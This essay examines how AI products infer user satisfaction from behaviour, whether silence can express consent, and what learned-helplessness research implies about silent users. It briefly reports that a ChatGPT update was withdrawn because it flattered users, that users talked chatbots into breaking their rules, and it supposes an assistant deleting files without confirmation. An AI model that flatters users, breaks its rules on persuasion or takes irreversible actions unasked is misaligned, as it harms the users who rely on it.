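# Reading User Satisfaction from Behaviour: Compliance, Complaints, Stress Signals and the Ambiguity of Silence

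## How systems read satisfaction from behaviour

User satisfaction estimation means estimating how content people are with a product from what they do with it. The makers of search engines, voice assistants, coding tools and chatbots all rely on it to some degree. They log whether users accept a suggestion, repeat a request, complain, leave or come back, and treat the log as evidence of what those users think. Each recorded act is a behavioural proxy, meaning that it stands in for what the person wants or thinks. Proxies cost little to collect and cover nearly everyone who uses the product. Their main weakness is that someone who agrees with the system can leave the same record as someone who has given up objecting to it.

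Suppose an AI assistant edits and files documents for an office worker. It used to propose each change and wait for her to click Accept, but after an update it saves every change immediately and shows a small notice with an Undo button. She works for three weeks without pressing Undo or writing to the company, and the system records that she approves. She may, since the update saves her dozens of clicks a day. But the log would be the same if she had overlooked the notice, or if she had disliked the change from the first morning, searched the settings for a way to bring back the old prompt, and given up when she found none.

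Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, has features that come close to this. It lets an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, edit a developer's files. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, the agent's edits in some set-ups stay "pending" until the developer selects Keep or Undo, but the editor has already saved them to disk, so her program runs with the changes in it. If she stages the file (marks it for the next saved version of the project), the editor keeps the pending edits automatically. One older set-up, due for removal in February 2027, can also keep edits after a countdown, which is off by default according to VS Code's *AI settings reference*. A developer who switches it on has chosen how the editor treats her later silence, whereas the office worker never made that choice.

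### Preference, satisfaction and welfare

A preference is a ranking of two options by which one the user would choose if offered both. Satisfaction is her own judgement of what she got. Welfare is how well things go for her, whether or not she knows it.

Suppose the office worker would take the old Accept prompt back if someone offered it. She still feels satisfied most evenings, because the folder looks tidy and she gets home earlier. But in the second week, the assistant merged two drafts of a contract and dropped a clause she will need next spring. So she prefers the old arrangement and feels satisfied under the new one, but the new one has left her worse off, and nothing she does in those three weeks could reveal that. Some philosophers define welfare as the fulfilment of preferences, but they usually mean the preferences of a well-informed person, and she did not know about the clause.

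Asking users directly would not close this gap. Choosing between two answers shows a user's preference and pressing a thumbs-up button shows satisfaction, but a user can do either without knowing about the harm. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of software developers at Google, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) note that their own measure has this problem, since a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer she does not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. They call this a fundamental challenge for any evaluation that relies on feedback.

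### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is an answer to a request for an evaluation, such as a star rating, a survey response or a choice between two answers shown side by side. Users give implicit feedback when they do something for their own purposes, such as copying an answer, rephrasing a question, swearing or closing the window, and a developer infers an evaluation from it.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort the implicit feedback that people type to chatbots into praise and four negative kinds: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out and supplying the correction, and asking for something the answer left out. They count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative, although people wouldn't ordinarily call it a complaint. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) instead used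 whether the person replied at all, how long the conversation went on and how cheerful the replies were. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse movement, which companies could already collect at scale, and eye tracking, which they mostly cannot yet.

Much of this material falls under compliance, complaints or stress. Compliance means doing, accepting or approving what the system asks or offers, whatever the reason; keeping an edit and renewing a subscription both count. A complaint is an overt objection, from a typed "no, undo that" to a letter to the company. A stress signal is a sign in words, voice, face or body that an observer reads as strain or frustration. Silence is the absence of any overt objection, and a silent user may leave the product or stay with it. The office worker stays. She complies, files no complaint and shows no strain that the software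 can detect, so she does well on all three measures. All three results could come from the single fact that she has gone quiet, so they should not be treated as independent evidence of satisfaction.

### From log to decision

The company turns her three weeks of behaviour into a decision about the product in four steps. First, the software logs that a change was saved, a notice was shown and Undo was not pressed. Then a rule labels each event or session as good, bad or something else. Next, the company aggregates the labels into either a metric, such as an approval rate, or a reward, which is a number that training pushes a model to increase. Finally, a person or an automated process acts on the result by keeping the update, withdrawing it or changing the model.

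The second step changes "no objection" to "approved". The log entry accurately records that she did not press Undo, but the "approved" label adds a claim about what she thought.

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019), a paper by Amazon researchers on the voice assistant Alexa, makes this step unusually explicit. It models each session as a chain of states that must end in either failure or success, with no end state for "unknown". A session fails if the user objects, for instance by saying "stop" when Alexa plays the wrong song, or if she walks away after Alexa reports that it cannot find the artist. Success is "defined as the absence of failure", so a session with no feedback counts as a success. This is a reasonable assumption for music, because a listener hears within seconds whether the song is right and can stop it with one word. The same rule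 would work badly for the office worker, because nothing alerts her to the missing clause.

Other developers label inaction differently:

- *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) has a language model judge whether a user's latest message is positive or negative feedback. Its instructions list among the positive signs that users "simply move on to the next stage". When the judge must choose between only two labels, the instructions also tell it to lean towards negative if a message sounds neutral.
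- RLinf, a software project for reinforcement learning (training by reward), modified a coding plug-in so that it logs a rejection if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds, as RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes.
- *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) refuses to read inaction either way. It writes *Y* for what the log shows (1 if the user copied the answer, 0 if not) and *Y\** for whether she really liked it, and points out that *Y* = 0 does not imply *Y\** = 0. People who like an answer and leave it uncopied are "positive and passive" in its terms.

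The same behaviour has opposite meanings under the RLinf rule and the Alexa rule, seemingly because the defaults differ. An ignored code suggestion disappears, while an ignored song keeps playing. Doing nothing accepts whatever the designer has set to happen next. The update in the office worker's case changed that default, so her inaction, which used to block an edit, now lets it through.

Labelling is uncertain even when users write something. *WildFeedback* (2024) searched 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to GPT models, and found expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8 percent. Liu and colleagues hand-labelled 34 conversations from the same collection and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. Their sample is tiny, but much of the difference must come from their counting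 every rephrasing and request for missing detail as feedback.

The ratio of satisfaction to dissatisfaction also varies between studies. In *WildFeedback*, dissatisfied conversations outnumber satisfied ones by 13,582 to 5,447. *How People Use ChatGPT*, an economics paper based on OpenAI's internal message data, used a model to sort users' follow-up messages into Good, Bad and Unknown, and by July 2025 Good was more than four times as common as Bad. The two papers cover different users and models, so both could be right. However, when human annotators sorted a test set the same way, they agreed with one another at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model agreed with their majority at 0.14. The annotators did not see the assistant's answers, which made the task harder. The scheme does include an Unknown category, so a follow-up that reveals nothing does not have to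 count as approval.

Once labelled behaviour is aggregated into a number, the labelling rule is hidden, and the number can change a model within hours. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model partly on what its customers do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor serves a version of the model to users, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from their interactions, converts these into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it. One round takes about five hours. In a comparison between groups of users on different versions, the agent's edits persisted in the code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. Better code would produce both changes, but in principle so would programmers who had stopped checking the edits and arguing with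 the agent. Cursor gives no sign that this happened.

### The case for behavioural proxies

Developers have good reasons to infer satisfaction from behaviour, and the first is that few users give ratings. Nam and colleagues sampled 372 developers who used an AI chat assistant inside Google's internal code editor between March and May 2025. Every answer came with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Over nine weeks and roughly 36,000 turns, the developers used these buttons about 200 times, on 0.6 percent of turns and in 2 percent of conversations. The sample included only people who had made more than ten requests, so it left out those who had barely tried the assistant. Nam and colleagues attribute the shortage of ratings to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. When they instead scanned prompts for praise and frustration, they found a signal in about 8 percent of interactions.

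With so few ratings, a handful of habitual raters can dominate the average, and people who choose to give feedback may also differ from other users. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that 86 percent of the ratings it examined were thumbs-up. Among the Google developers, negative remarks in prompts outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. These are different products and different kinds of evidence, but a company that relied on one channel alone could conclude that its users were mostly satisfied or mostly dissatisfied, depending on the channel. In LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where people compare chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that drew written praise were of the lowest quality. Many came from users who were trying to talk the model into breaking its rules and thanked it when it did.

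Surveys could reach a more representative sample, but they interrupt people, and people misreport. In 2012, for example, Dell and colleagues described how study participants tend to favour whatever they believe the researcher has built. Server logs avoid that bias because no researcher is present.

Search engines and recommender systems have also learned successfully from clicks and similar signals for more than two decades. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* cites this history in arguing that chatbots should do the same. The analogy is imperfect. A person who clicks the fourth search result has passed over three others, so the engine can infer something about how she ranks them. A chatbot usually offers a single answer, and the same paper notes that users seldom follow the links in it.

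I accept the argument from scarcity: a developer who threw out all behavioural evidence would know almost nothing about the 98 percent of conversations without a rating. But *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* finds that implicit data, like ratings, has selection bias, because the chance that an uncopied answer was welcome varies from case to case.

### What AI companies say they measure

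In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it tries out new versions of ChatGPT on a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage patterns. It had just released an update based on such results, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. Three days after the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger.

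In August, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for". It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as evidence that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It promised better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Whether users did what they came for is close to what they would want a company to measure, but OpenAI does not explain there how it finds out what someone came for or whether she got it. Returning is easy to count, but it is a form of compliance, as with the office worker who returns every morning because her documents are there.

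When OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in January 2026, it said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also said that advertisements would not influence answers and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user.

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI released figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a break reminder appeared. OpenAI offered this as a sign that its safeguards work, but judging that would require knowing how many teenagers end equally long chats within five minutes when no reminder appears. OpenAI also treats a user leaving as a success, whereas the Alexa paper treated a user walking away after an error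 as a failure.

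## What consent requires, and when silence can express it

When the company labels the office worker's silence "approved", it implies that she consented to the update. Consent is a free and informed agreement by someone who could have refused. It changes what other people may do. A man who walks into a stranger's kitchen is trespassing unless the owner has let him in. Acquiescence is going along without agreeing, and it gives nobody permission, although it often looks the same as consent from outside.

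### A state of mind or an act

Philosophers disagree about what a person has to do to consent. *Overview on the metaphysics of consent* (2019), a summary of a handbook chapter by Schnüriger, contrasts two main answers, the Mental View and the Performative View.

On the mental view, consent is a state of mind, which Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, identifies as waiving one's objection to what another person does. Words and gestures are evidence of consent, not part of it, though they affect how much blame someone deserves for acting with or without it. On the performative view, consent is an act that communicates permission, much as a promise communicates a commitment. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, similarly defines consent as giving someone else a right to act in an area where normally only the consenter may act, by expressing the intention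 to give that right.

The accounts disagree when thought and behaviour don't match. Suppose the office worker reads the notice, thinks "fine, it can do that", and goes on typing. On the mental view she has consented, though the company has no good evidence of it. On the performative view she hasn't, because she communicated nothing. Now suppose she clicks a button marked "I agree" while inwardly refusing. Simmons holds that people can consent insincerely, as they can make promises they don't mean to keep, so her click would count as consent. Alexander would have to deny that she consented, but he could add that the company was hardly to blame for relying on it. *Permissive consent* rejects both accounts, as well as a hybrid on which consent is a mental act plus the behaviour that signals it. It argues that consent changes other people's reasons for acting in a way that a private thought cannot.

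If consent is a state of mind, silence can only be evidence of it, and the company has to find out how often silent people consent. Silence can itself be consent if consent is an act, but only where people understand silence as a signal. Either way, the company has to look at the circumstances before treating silence as consent.

Simmons also points out that people use "consent" loosely to mean an attitude of approval. An employee can consent to a night shift she dreads, and a customer can love a change that nobody asked her about. Satisfaction is an attitude, so the company could measure it perfectly and still not know who had consented.

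### Information, competence, voluntariness and refusal

In the encyclopedia entry *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) asks in what respects a person must be informed, free and competent for her consent to create a permission. These conditions are hard to apply.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that to consent, a competent person who acts voluntarily must also understand what she is authorising. Suppose a user tells an assistant to tidy her downloads folder, and without showing her a list, it deletes forty old installers and the only scan of her passport. She seems to have consented to losing the installers but not the scan. If consent required her to foresee every consequence, though, nobody could consent to anything. Alexander calls the question of how much she must understand difficult and undertheorised. A workable rule might be that she must know the facts that would probably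 have changed her instruction.

A person's competence to consent can come and go. A man with early dementia might manage his money well in the morning and get confused at night. If he tells his assistant at nine in the evening to pay a caller who claims to be from his bank, his "yes" looks the same in the log as the one he gave at breakfast for the gas bill. But he can still choose a film at that hour, and he would be right to resent an assistant that ignored everything he said in the evening, even if that kept his savings safer.

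Consent must also be voluntary, which for Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, rules out agreement extracted by coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that consent to clearly unjust institutions does not bind, because such institutions are themselves a kind of extortion. Simmons replies that extortion undermines consent by putting pressure on the person consenting, which an unjust institution may not do. If mistreating others were enough to void consent, no promise to a scoundrel would bind. So a user can freely accept terms from a company that mistreats its staff, but not if the company threatens to erase her archive unless she signs.

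Whether someone could have refused is hardest to judge when they are content. Suppose the office worker likes the update and would have accepted it if asked, but the company gave her no choice. On Alexander's account she may count as consenting, since she either has no objection to waive or has already waived it. On the definition used here she has not consented, because her agreement had no effect on whether she got the update. She lacked an effective refusal, meaning a way to say no that she knows about, that she can use without undue hardship, and that changes what happens.

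### Submission to claimed authority

In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a woman who let the police into her house had consented to a search. Four white officers went to the home of Hattie Leath, a 66-year-old Black widow who lived at the end of an isolated, mile-long dirt road. One of them told her he had a warrant to search the house. She said "Go ahead" and opened the door, and they found a rifle that prosecutors used as evidence against her grandson. When the defence challenged the search, the prosecutor relied on her consent rather than on a warrant, and the state courts agreed that she had consented.

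The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. A prosecutor who relies on consent must prove that the person gave it freely, and showing "no more than acquiescence to a claim of lawful authority" is not enough. An officer who claims to have a warrant is telling the occupant that she has no right to resist, so people tend to open the door whether or not they mind the search. Wisconsin's courts have since followed this principle, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Consent* (2007).

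Mrs Leath's testimony complicates the case, because she told the hearing that nobody had threatened her and that she let the officers search of "my own free will". The majority gave this little weight, partly because the transcript had merged lawyers' questions and her answers into one continuous statement, which attributed some of the lawyers' words to her. She had also testified that she believed the officer when he said he had a warrant. Even if the transcript was accurate, nothing she said showed that the officers would have been welcome without a warrant, a situation that Justice Harlan, who agreed with the result, noted she "never faced".

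Software often makes a similar claim of authority. Suppose a window reads "Your assistant now saves changes automatically" and has a single button marked OK. A user who clicks it has done something overt, but the company can't infer which button she would have chosen if there had been two. Acquiescence can therefore look like a "yes" as well as like silence. A product team can reasonably act on weaker proof than the police when it rearranges a menu. But Harlan's point is about what her answer can show, so it applies whether the stakes are high or low.

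### Locke's traveller and Hume's sleeping passenger

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, the English philosopher John Locke held that nobody can come under political power without his own consent. Since very few people expressly consent to their government, he also relied on tacit consent. In the passages that Simmons quotes, Locke counts anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, whether by owning land or just travelling on the highway, as having consented to obey its laws. Website operators make a similar claim when their terms state that anyone who continues to use the service accepts them.

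Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* that staying put implies consent only if a person believes he has a choice. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages is not free to leave his country. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a ship master's authority by staying on board, when he was carried there asleep and would drown if he left.

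Hume's condition about belief also applies when the belief is mistaken. If the office worker concludes that nobody can bring the old prompt back, her staying does not express consent, even if a setting three menus down would restore it. Hume did allow one fairly good case of tacit consent, that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. Someone who buys an assistant after reading about its automatic saving would be in a similar position.

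Simmons thinks Locke confused signs of consent with acts that merely imply it. An act can imply consent in three ways. It can show that the person would have agreed if asked, it can be pointless unless she is ready to agree, or it can bind her as though she had agreed, as joining a baseball game may bind a player to the umpire's decisions. She has not given consent in any of these cases. Returning to an assistant every morning might show that a user would have agreed to the update, but that is a guess, because nobody asked her.

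The legal philosopher Joseph Raz set a less demanding standard. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* gives his example of a park with a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. Visitors usually enter to enjoy themselves, without intending to take on an obligation. For Raz, an action or omission can be consent if the person believes that it will change what others may or must do, and that observers will understand it that way. By this standard, some users who knowingly carry on after reading new terms would count as consenting, but users who never saw a notice of those terms would not.

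### Simmons's meeting

Simmons does think that silence can express consent. In his example, Chairman Jones tells a company's board that next week's compulsory meeting will take place on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks. The members have consented, and they now have an obligation to come on Tuesday. "Tacit" describes how they expressed their consent, which binds them as fully as a spoken "aye" would. As with any other consent, they must give it knowingly and voluntarily. Simmons adds five conditions for silence:

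1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent or refusal, and the person knows this. A board member who has fallen asleep consents to nothing.
2. There is a definite and reasonably long period in which objections are invited or plainly in order, and the person knows how to object.
3. The moment after which objections no longer count is obvious, or someone makes it clear.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy. Simmons imagines a board whose members can dissent only by performing a perfect back handspring.
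5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the person. A member who may lose his job and go to prison for objecting does not consent by keeping quiet.

Silence can still count as consent when objecting would cause minor discomfort, such as when the members are nervous about contradicting Jones or worry that he won't give them a lift to the station. Simmons admits that the fifth condition is open to dispute, since one could also describe silence out of fear as real consent that does not bind. He thinks the choice matters little, because the frightened person has no obligation under either description.

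An AI assistant might write, "I will delete these files in ten minutes unless you object," or it might change how it handles files without announcing it.

| Condition | Ten-minute warning | Unannounced change |
|---|---|---|
| She knows that her answer matters | Fails if she has not read the message | Fails |
| She has enough time and knows how to object | Often fails, since ten minutes is less than a lunch break | Fails, as there is no period for objections |
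| The deadline is clear | Met, if she can see when the message arrived | Fails, as there is no deadline |
| Objecting is easy | Met, if typing "no" stops the deletion | Fails, as she has no known way to object |
| Objecting has no terrible consequences | Met, as the files simply stay | Nothing suggests a penalty, but she has no occasion to object |

The unannounced change fails the first four conditions for every user, so silence about it cannot express consent. Whether silence after the warning expresses consent depends on the user's circumstances. If she is at her desk, reads the message, recognises the files and chooses not to object, she has consented much as the board did. If she is at lunch, she has not consented, but the assistant receives the same silence. To treat silence as consent, the assistant would need some sign that she had read the message, and it would have to give her more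 than ten minutes if the deletion is permanent. The message also has to identify the files, since consent must be given knowingly and "these files" may include something she would want to keep.

The office worker's update falls between the two. Her notice has an Undo button that is easy to press, but it reverses only a single edit and leaves the new way of saving in place. Unless she knows of another way to object to the update itself, her three weeks of silence cannot express consent to it.

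Simmons waives his conditions when the person confirms that she means her silence as consent. A developer who turns on the countdown in VS Code comes close to confirming this in advance. She gives the editor permission to keep edits under the rule she chose, though that would not settle whether she consented to a particular edit she never saw.

### The European rule on silence

European data-protection law is stricter than Simmons. Recital 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, states that "Silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent." The regulation's definition of consent requires a statement or a "clear affirmative action". The United Kingdom has kept the recital, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 32 UK GDPR* shows.

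The leading case concerns an online lottery that the German company Planet49 ran in 2013. Entrants saw two boxes. To take part, they had to tick the first, which allowed sponsors to send them marketing. The second was already ticked and let Planet49 place cookies (small files that identify a visitor's browser) to track entrants' interests on advertisers' websites. A federation of consumer organisations sued. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that leaving the second box ticked was not valid consent. Its main practical reason was that nobody can objectively establish whether a user who left the tick in place had agreed. The user might not have read the text beside the box, or even noticed the box.

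Any silent website visitor, like a sleeping board member, may not have noticed what they are supposedly agreeing to. Chairman Jones can look round the table to see who is awake, but Planet49 could not check whether its visitors were paying attention. That may be why silence should never count as consent on a website, though it sometimes can in a meeting.

The judges also rejected Planet49's argument that pressing the button to enter the lottery showed consent to the cookies. Consent has to be specific, so a company cannot infer it from a wish the user expressed for another purpose. The German court had not asked whether people consent "freely" if they must accept advertising to enter a lottery, so the judges left that question open. Someone who refuses the advertising loses only a chance at a prize, but an employee who refuses software her employer requires may lose her job.

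The rule covers consent to the processing of personal data and, for cookies, to storing information on a user's device. It does not determine whether an assistant may delete a file or whether a company may read satisfaction from a log. Consent is also not the only lawful basis for processing personal data. But the court's doubt about what can be proved from a box the user left untouched applies equally to an Undo button the user never pressed.

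### The case for opt-out defaults

The opposing view is that silence is enough when little is at stake and refusing is easy. The appeal court in Frankfurt had accepted Planet49's second box because it thought users would realise they could untick it and the text was clear enough. German law at the time also let online services build advertising profiles under pseudonyms if users had been told of their right to object and had not objected. In political philosophy, *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) defends a version of tacit consent that consists in the absence of active dissent. Cíbik gives weight to the fact that citizens are not resisting, whereas Simmons would ask whether they ever faced a proper choice.

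Opt-out defaults also save effort. An assistant that asked permission for every minor edit would be unusable, and people who face dozens of prompts a day may start clicking without reading, which makes their explicit approval less meaningful. Even recital 32 requires electronic requests for consent not to be unnecessarily disruptive. If an assistant sorts holiday photos by date, tells the user and offers a button that restores the old order, requiring explicit approval first would be excessive.

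These are good reasons to allow the default, but they don't show that the user agreed to it. Sorting her photos is acceptable because it does little harm and she can reverse it, which would be true even if she never noticed. The company may therefore keep the default, but it should record "no objection" instead of "approved". A permanent deletion may do great harm and she cannot reverse it, so the company needs her actual consent.

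In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) defends Locke with a middle position, treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, which contrary evidence can overturn. This suits the photo album, where a user who dislikes the new order will probably press the button. It works less well for the office worker, because the company would learn of her disagreement only if she expressed it. She may have stopped trying because of learned helplessness, or come to want only what the software still offers (an adaptive preference). In either case, the company would have no evidence to overturn the presumption.

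## Learned helplessness and the other reasons people stay quiet

Learned helplessness is passivity that follows bad events a person or animal could not control, and persists even when control becomes possible. Psychologists first described it in dogs in the 1960s. If the office worker has it, she might not use a setting that restores her old prompt, even after a colleague shows her where it is. But she could also have stopped looking because she correctly concluded that no such setting exists. People also keep quiet for several reasons that don't involve giving up.

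### Escapable and inescapable shock

Earlier experiments at the University of Pennsylvania had found that dogs often failed to escape electric shocks if they had already received shocks they could not stop. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) asked whether this was caused by the shock itself or the lack of control over it.

They used 24 mongrel dogs in three groups of eight. They strapped each dog in the first group into a hammock and gave it 64 shocks through its hind feet, and the dog could end each shock by pressing a panel beside its head. Dogs in the second group received the same number of shocks in the same hammock, but pressing the panel did nothing. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the first group's average for the corresponding shock. The third group received no shocks.

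The next day, each dog had ten trials in a box with two compartments and a shoulder-high barrier between them. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. Every dog could now avoid the shock by jumping the barrier within those ten seconds, or end it by jumping later. If a dog didn't jump, the trial ended a minute after the lights dimmed.

| Shocks on the first day | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
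|---|---|---|
| Escapable | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Inescapable | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| None | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The first two groups had received about the same amount of shock, so pain or exhaustion alone can't easily explain the difference. But the matching was looser than many later accounts suggest. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes each dog in the second group as paired with a partner whose presses ended the shock for both, whereas the original paper used group averages. Seligman and Maier also excluded two dogs from the first group because the dogs never learned to press the panel, which might have made that group look better than it was. One later escaped normally in the box, and the other was too ill for the test.

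Seligman and Maier proposed that the dogs in the second group had learned that nothing they did affected the shock. In terms of probabilities:

*P*(shock ends | the dog acts) = *P*(shock ends | the dog does not act)

An animal that expects its actions to make no difference has no incentive to try, and it may not notice when trying works. Some of the passive dogs jumped the barrier once or twice and then went back to taking the shock, whereas a dog that has not previously received inescapable shocks usually jumps sooner after each success.

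In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to escape shocks in the box before receiving inescapable ones in the hammock. They still escaped normally when they returned to the box. While in the hammock, they had also pressed the useless panels more often than dogs without that training. If people are similar, a user whose first few complaints to a company got results might keep complaining long after the company stopped reading them. A newcomer whose complaints were never read might give up within a week.

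### Dragging the dogs to safety

Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, tried to reverse the effect in four dogs from the first experiment. In two sessions a week apart, these dogs had endured almost every shock in the box without escaping. The experimenters took away the barrier, leaving only a divider five inches high. They also opened a window on the safe side and called "Here, boy". One dog began to cross reliably after 20 such trials.

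The other three stayed silent and motionless. The experimenters leashed them and pulled them across to the safe side 20, 35 and 50 times, respectively, before they began to cross by themselves. The pulling took less force as the trials went on. Afterwards all four dogs escaped or avoided every shock, even with the barrier back at its full height.

The study treated only four dogs and had no untreated group to show whether time alone would have helped. Still, the dogs consistently failed to escape before the treatment and consistently succeeded after it. For most of them, making escape easier and inviting them to try it was not enough, and they had to experience it working many times. This suggests testing whether quiet users agree by letting them refuse and see that the refusal works.

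A dog new to the box howls and runs about when the shock starts. The dogs in this study did the same at first, then went quiet. Someone who judged their distress by the howling would have concluded that they were getting used to the shock, but Overmier and Seligman had found in the earlier Pennsylvania experiments that dogs with this history failed to escape even stronger shocks. Seligman and colleagues defined helplessness as what the animal had learned, and left open whether it also felt helpless.

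### Students and a loud tone

In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, Hiroto (1974) used 96 psychology students and a loud tone instead of dogs and shock. Two groups heard the tone through earphones 30 times, at 110 decibels. Hiroto told both groups that they could do something to stop it. One group could stop it by pressing a red button, but for the other the button did nothing. A third group skipped this stage.

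All the students then got a different device, a box with a sliding knob. The tone stopped if they moved the knob to one end on one trial and to the opposite end on the next. Students who had been unable to stop the tone earlier failed on more than half of the 18 trials. Those whose button had worked failed on 13 percent, and those who had skipped the first stage failed on 11 percent.

Unlike Seligman and Maier, Hiroto did not match the groups' exposure. Students with the useless button heard five seconds of noise each time, against an average of 1.4 seconds for those who could stop it, so some of the effect may have come from the extra noise. Hiroto replied that both groups found the tone about equally unpleasant, rating it 3.55 and 3.66 on a seven-point scale. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because people can find a noise equally unpleasant and still be more tired after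 hearing more than three times as much of it.

Hiroto also varied how he introduced the box, telling half of the students that stopping the tone depended on their skill, and the other half that it was a guessing game and the solution was up to him. The box worked the same way for everyone. Students who thought they were guessing moved the knob in time to prevent the tone on an average of 3.2 trials, compared with 6.1 for the others. The description made no clear difference to how often students failed to stop the tone at all. So people may act later or less often simply because someone has told them they don't control the outcome.

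Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that failing at a mental task could have a similar effect. People who had worked on problems with no solution were later worse at escaping a noise, and people who had heard an inescapable noise were later worse at solving anagrams. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to using ordinary software, because users often get stuck but are seldom hurt.

### Two revisions of the theory

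*Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) pointed out that the original theory did not explain why some people give up on one task while others give up on everything. The theory also did not distinguish outcomes that nobody can control from outcomes that only some people can't control. If nobody in the office can restore the old prompt, the office worker is in a different position from someone whose colleagues have all managed it.

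Abramson and colleagues proposed that when people notice they have no control, they look for a cause, and that the cause they settle on affects their expectations and self-esteem. If the cause seems permanent, they expect to be helpless for a long time, and if it affects many areas of life, they expect to be helpless in many situations. If it seems to lie in themselves, their self-esteem falls. The office worker might think "this version doesn't have the setting" or "I'm hopeless with computers", and her behaviour this week would be the same. But with the first explanation she will probably try again after the next update, while with the second she may not look for settings in the next program either.

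In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, depressed people did much better on anagrams when they blamed an earlier failure on how hard the problems were instead of on themselves. Users who blame the company may therefore be less prone to helplessness than users who blame themselves, even if they are angrier.

In the second, more drastic revision, *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) concluded that their original theory "got it backwards". They now think passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged bad events. An animal instead learns that it has control, and this prevents the passivity.

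The evidence comes mostly from rats that could end a shock to the tail by turning a wheel. Baratta and colleagues explain that prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which produce the later passivity. When a rat detects that turning the wheel ends the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex inhibits these cells. Researchers tested this by switching off that part of the cortex while rats had control. The rats turned the wheel as well as before, but afterwards they were as passive as rats without control. When the researchers instead activated that part of the cortex in rats without control, those rats later escaped normally.

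If the revised theory also holds for people, a long run of bad experiences could be enough to make a user passive, unless she learns that she can affect what happens. She wouldn't first have to conclude that complaining is pointless. A company that wants her to speak up would then have to show her that what she says has an effect, not just stop ignoring her.

However, control doesn't always protect rats. Nearly all the early work used males. Female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but afterwards they were as passive as females without control. They seemed to turn it out of habit, using a different brain circuit. Control did protect them once researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex. Baratta and colleagues don't know whether humans show a similar sex difference.

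This revision casts doubt only on the word "learned". The definition of learned helplessness used here still holds because it describes when the passivity occurs, not how the brain produces it.

### Being right that objecting is useless

People are resigned when they stop objecting because they believe objecting changes nothing, and they can be right. In the 1967 experiment, the dogs whose panels did nothing typically stopped pressing them after about 30 shocks, which was sensible. Their passivity became a mistake only the next day, when they could have jumped the barrier. Someone who watched the dogs without knowing how the equipment worked could not have told on which day passivity was a mistake.

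Likewise, to tell whether a silent user is helpless or correctly resigned, a company has to check whether an objection would have achieved anything. It can do this without studying her behaviour, for example by sending a complaint through its own feedback form and seeing what happens.

UXmatters' *Learned Helplessness in AI-Assisted Work* (2026) shows how easily learned helplessness and satisfaction get confused. The article gives a researcher's impressions, without figures, from interviewing people about the AI tools they use at work. It describes tools that repeat a recommendation after the user has corrected it several times, and error reports that get no reply. Users eventually stop correcting such tools. When the interviewer asked what they would change about the AI, some said things like "I don't think about it that way anymore."

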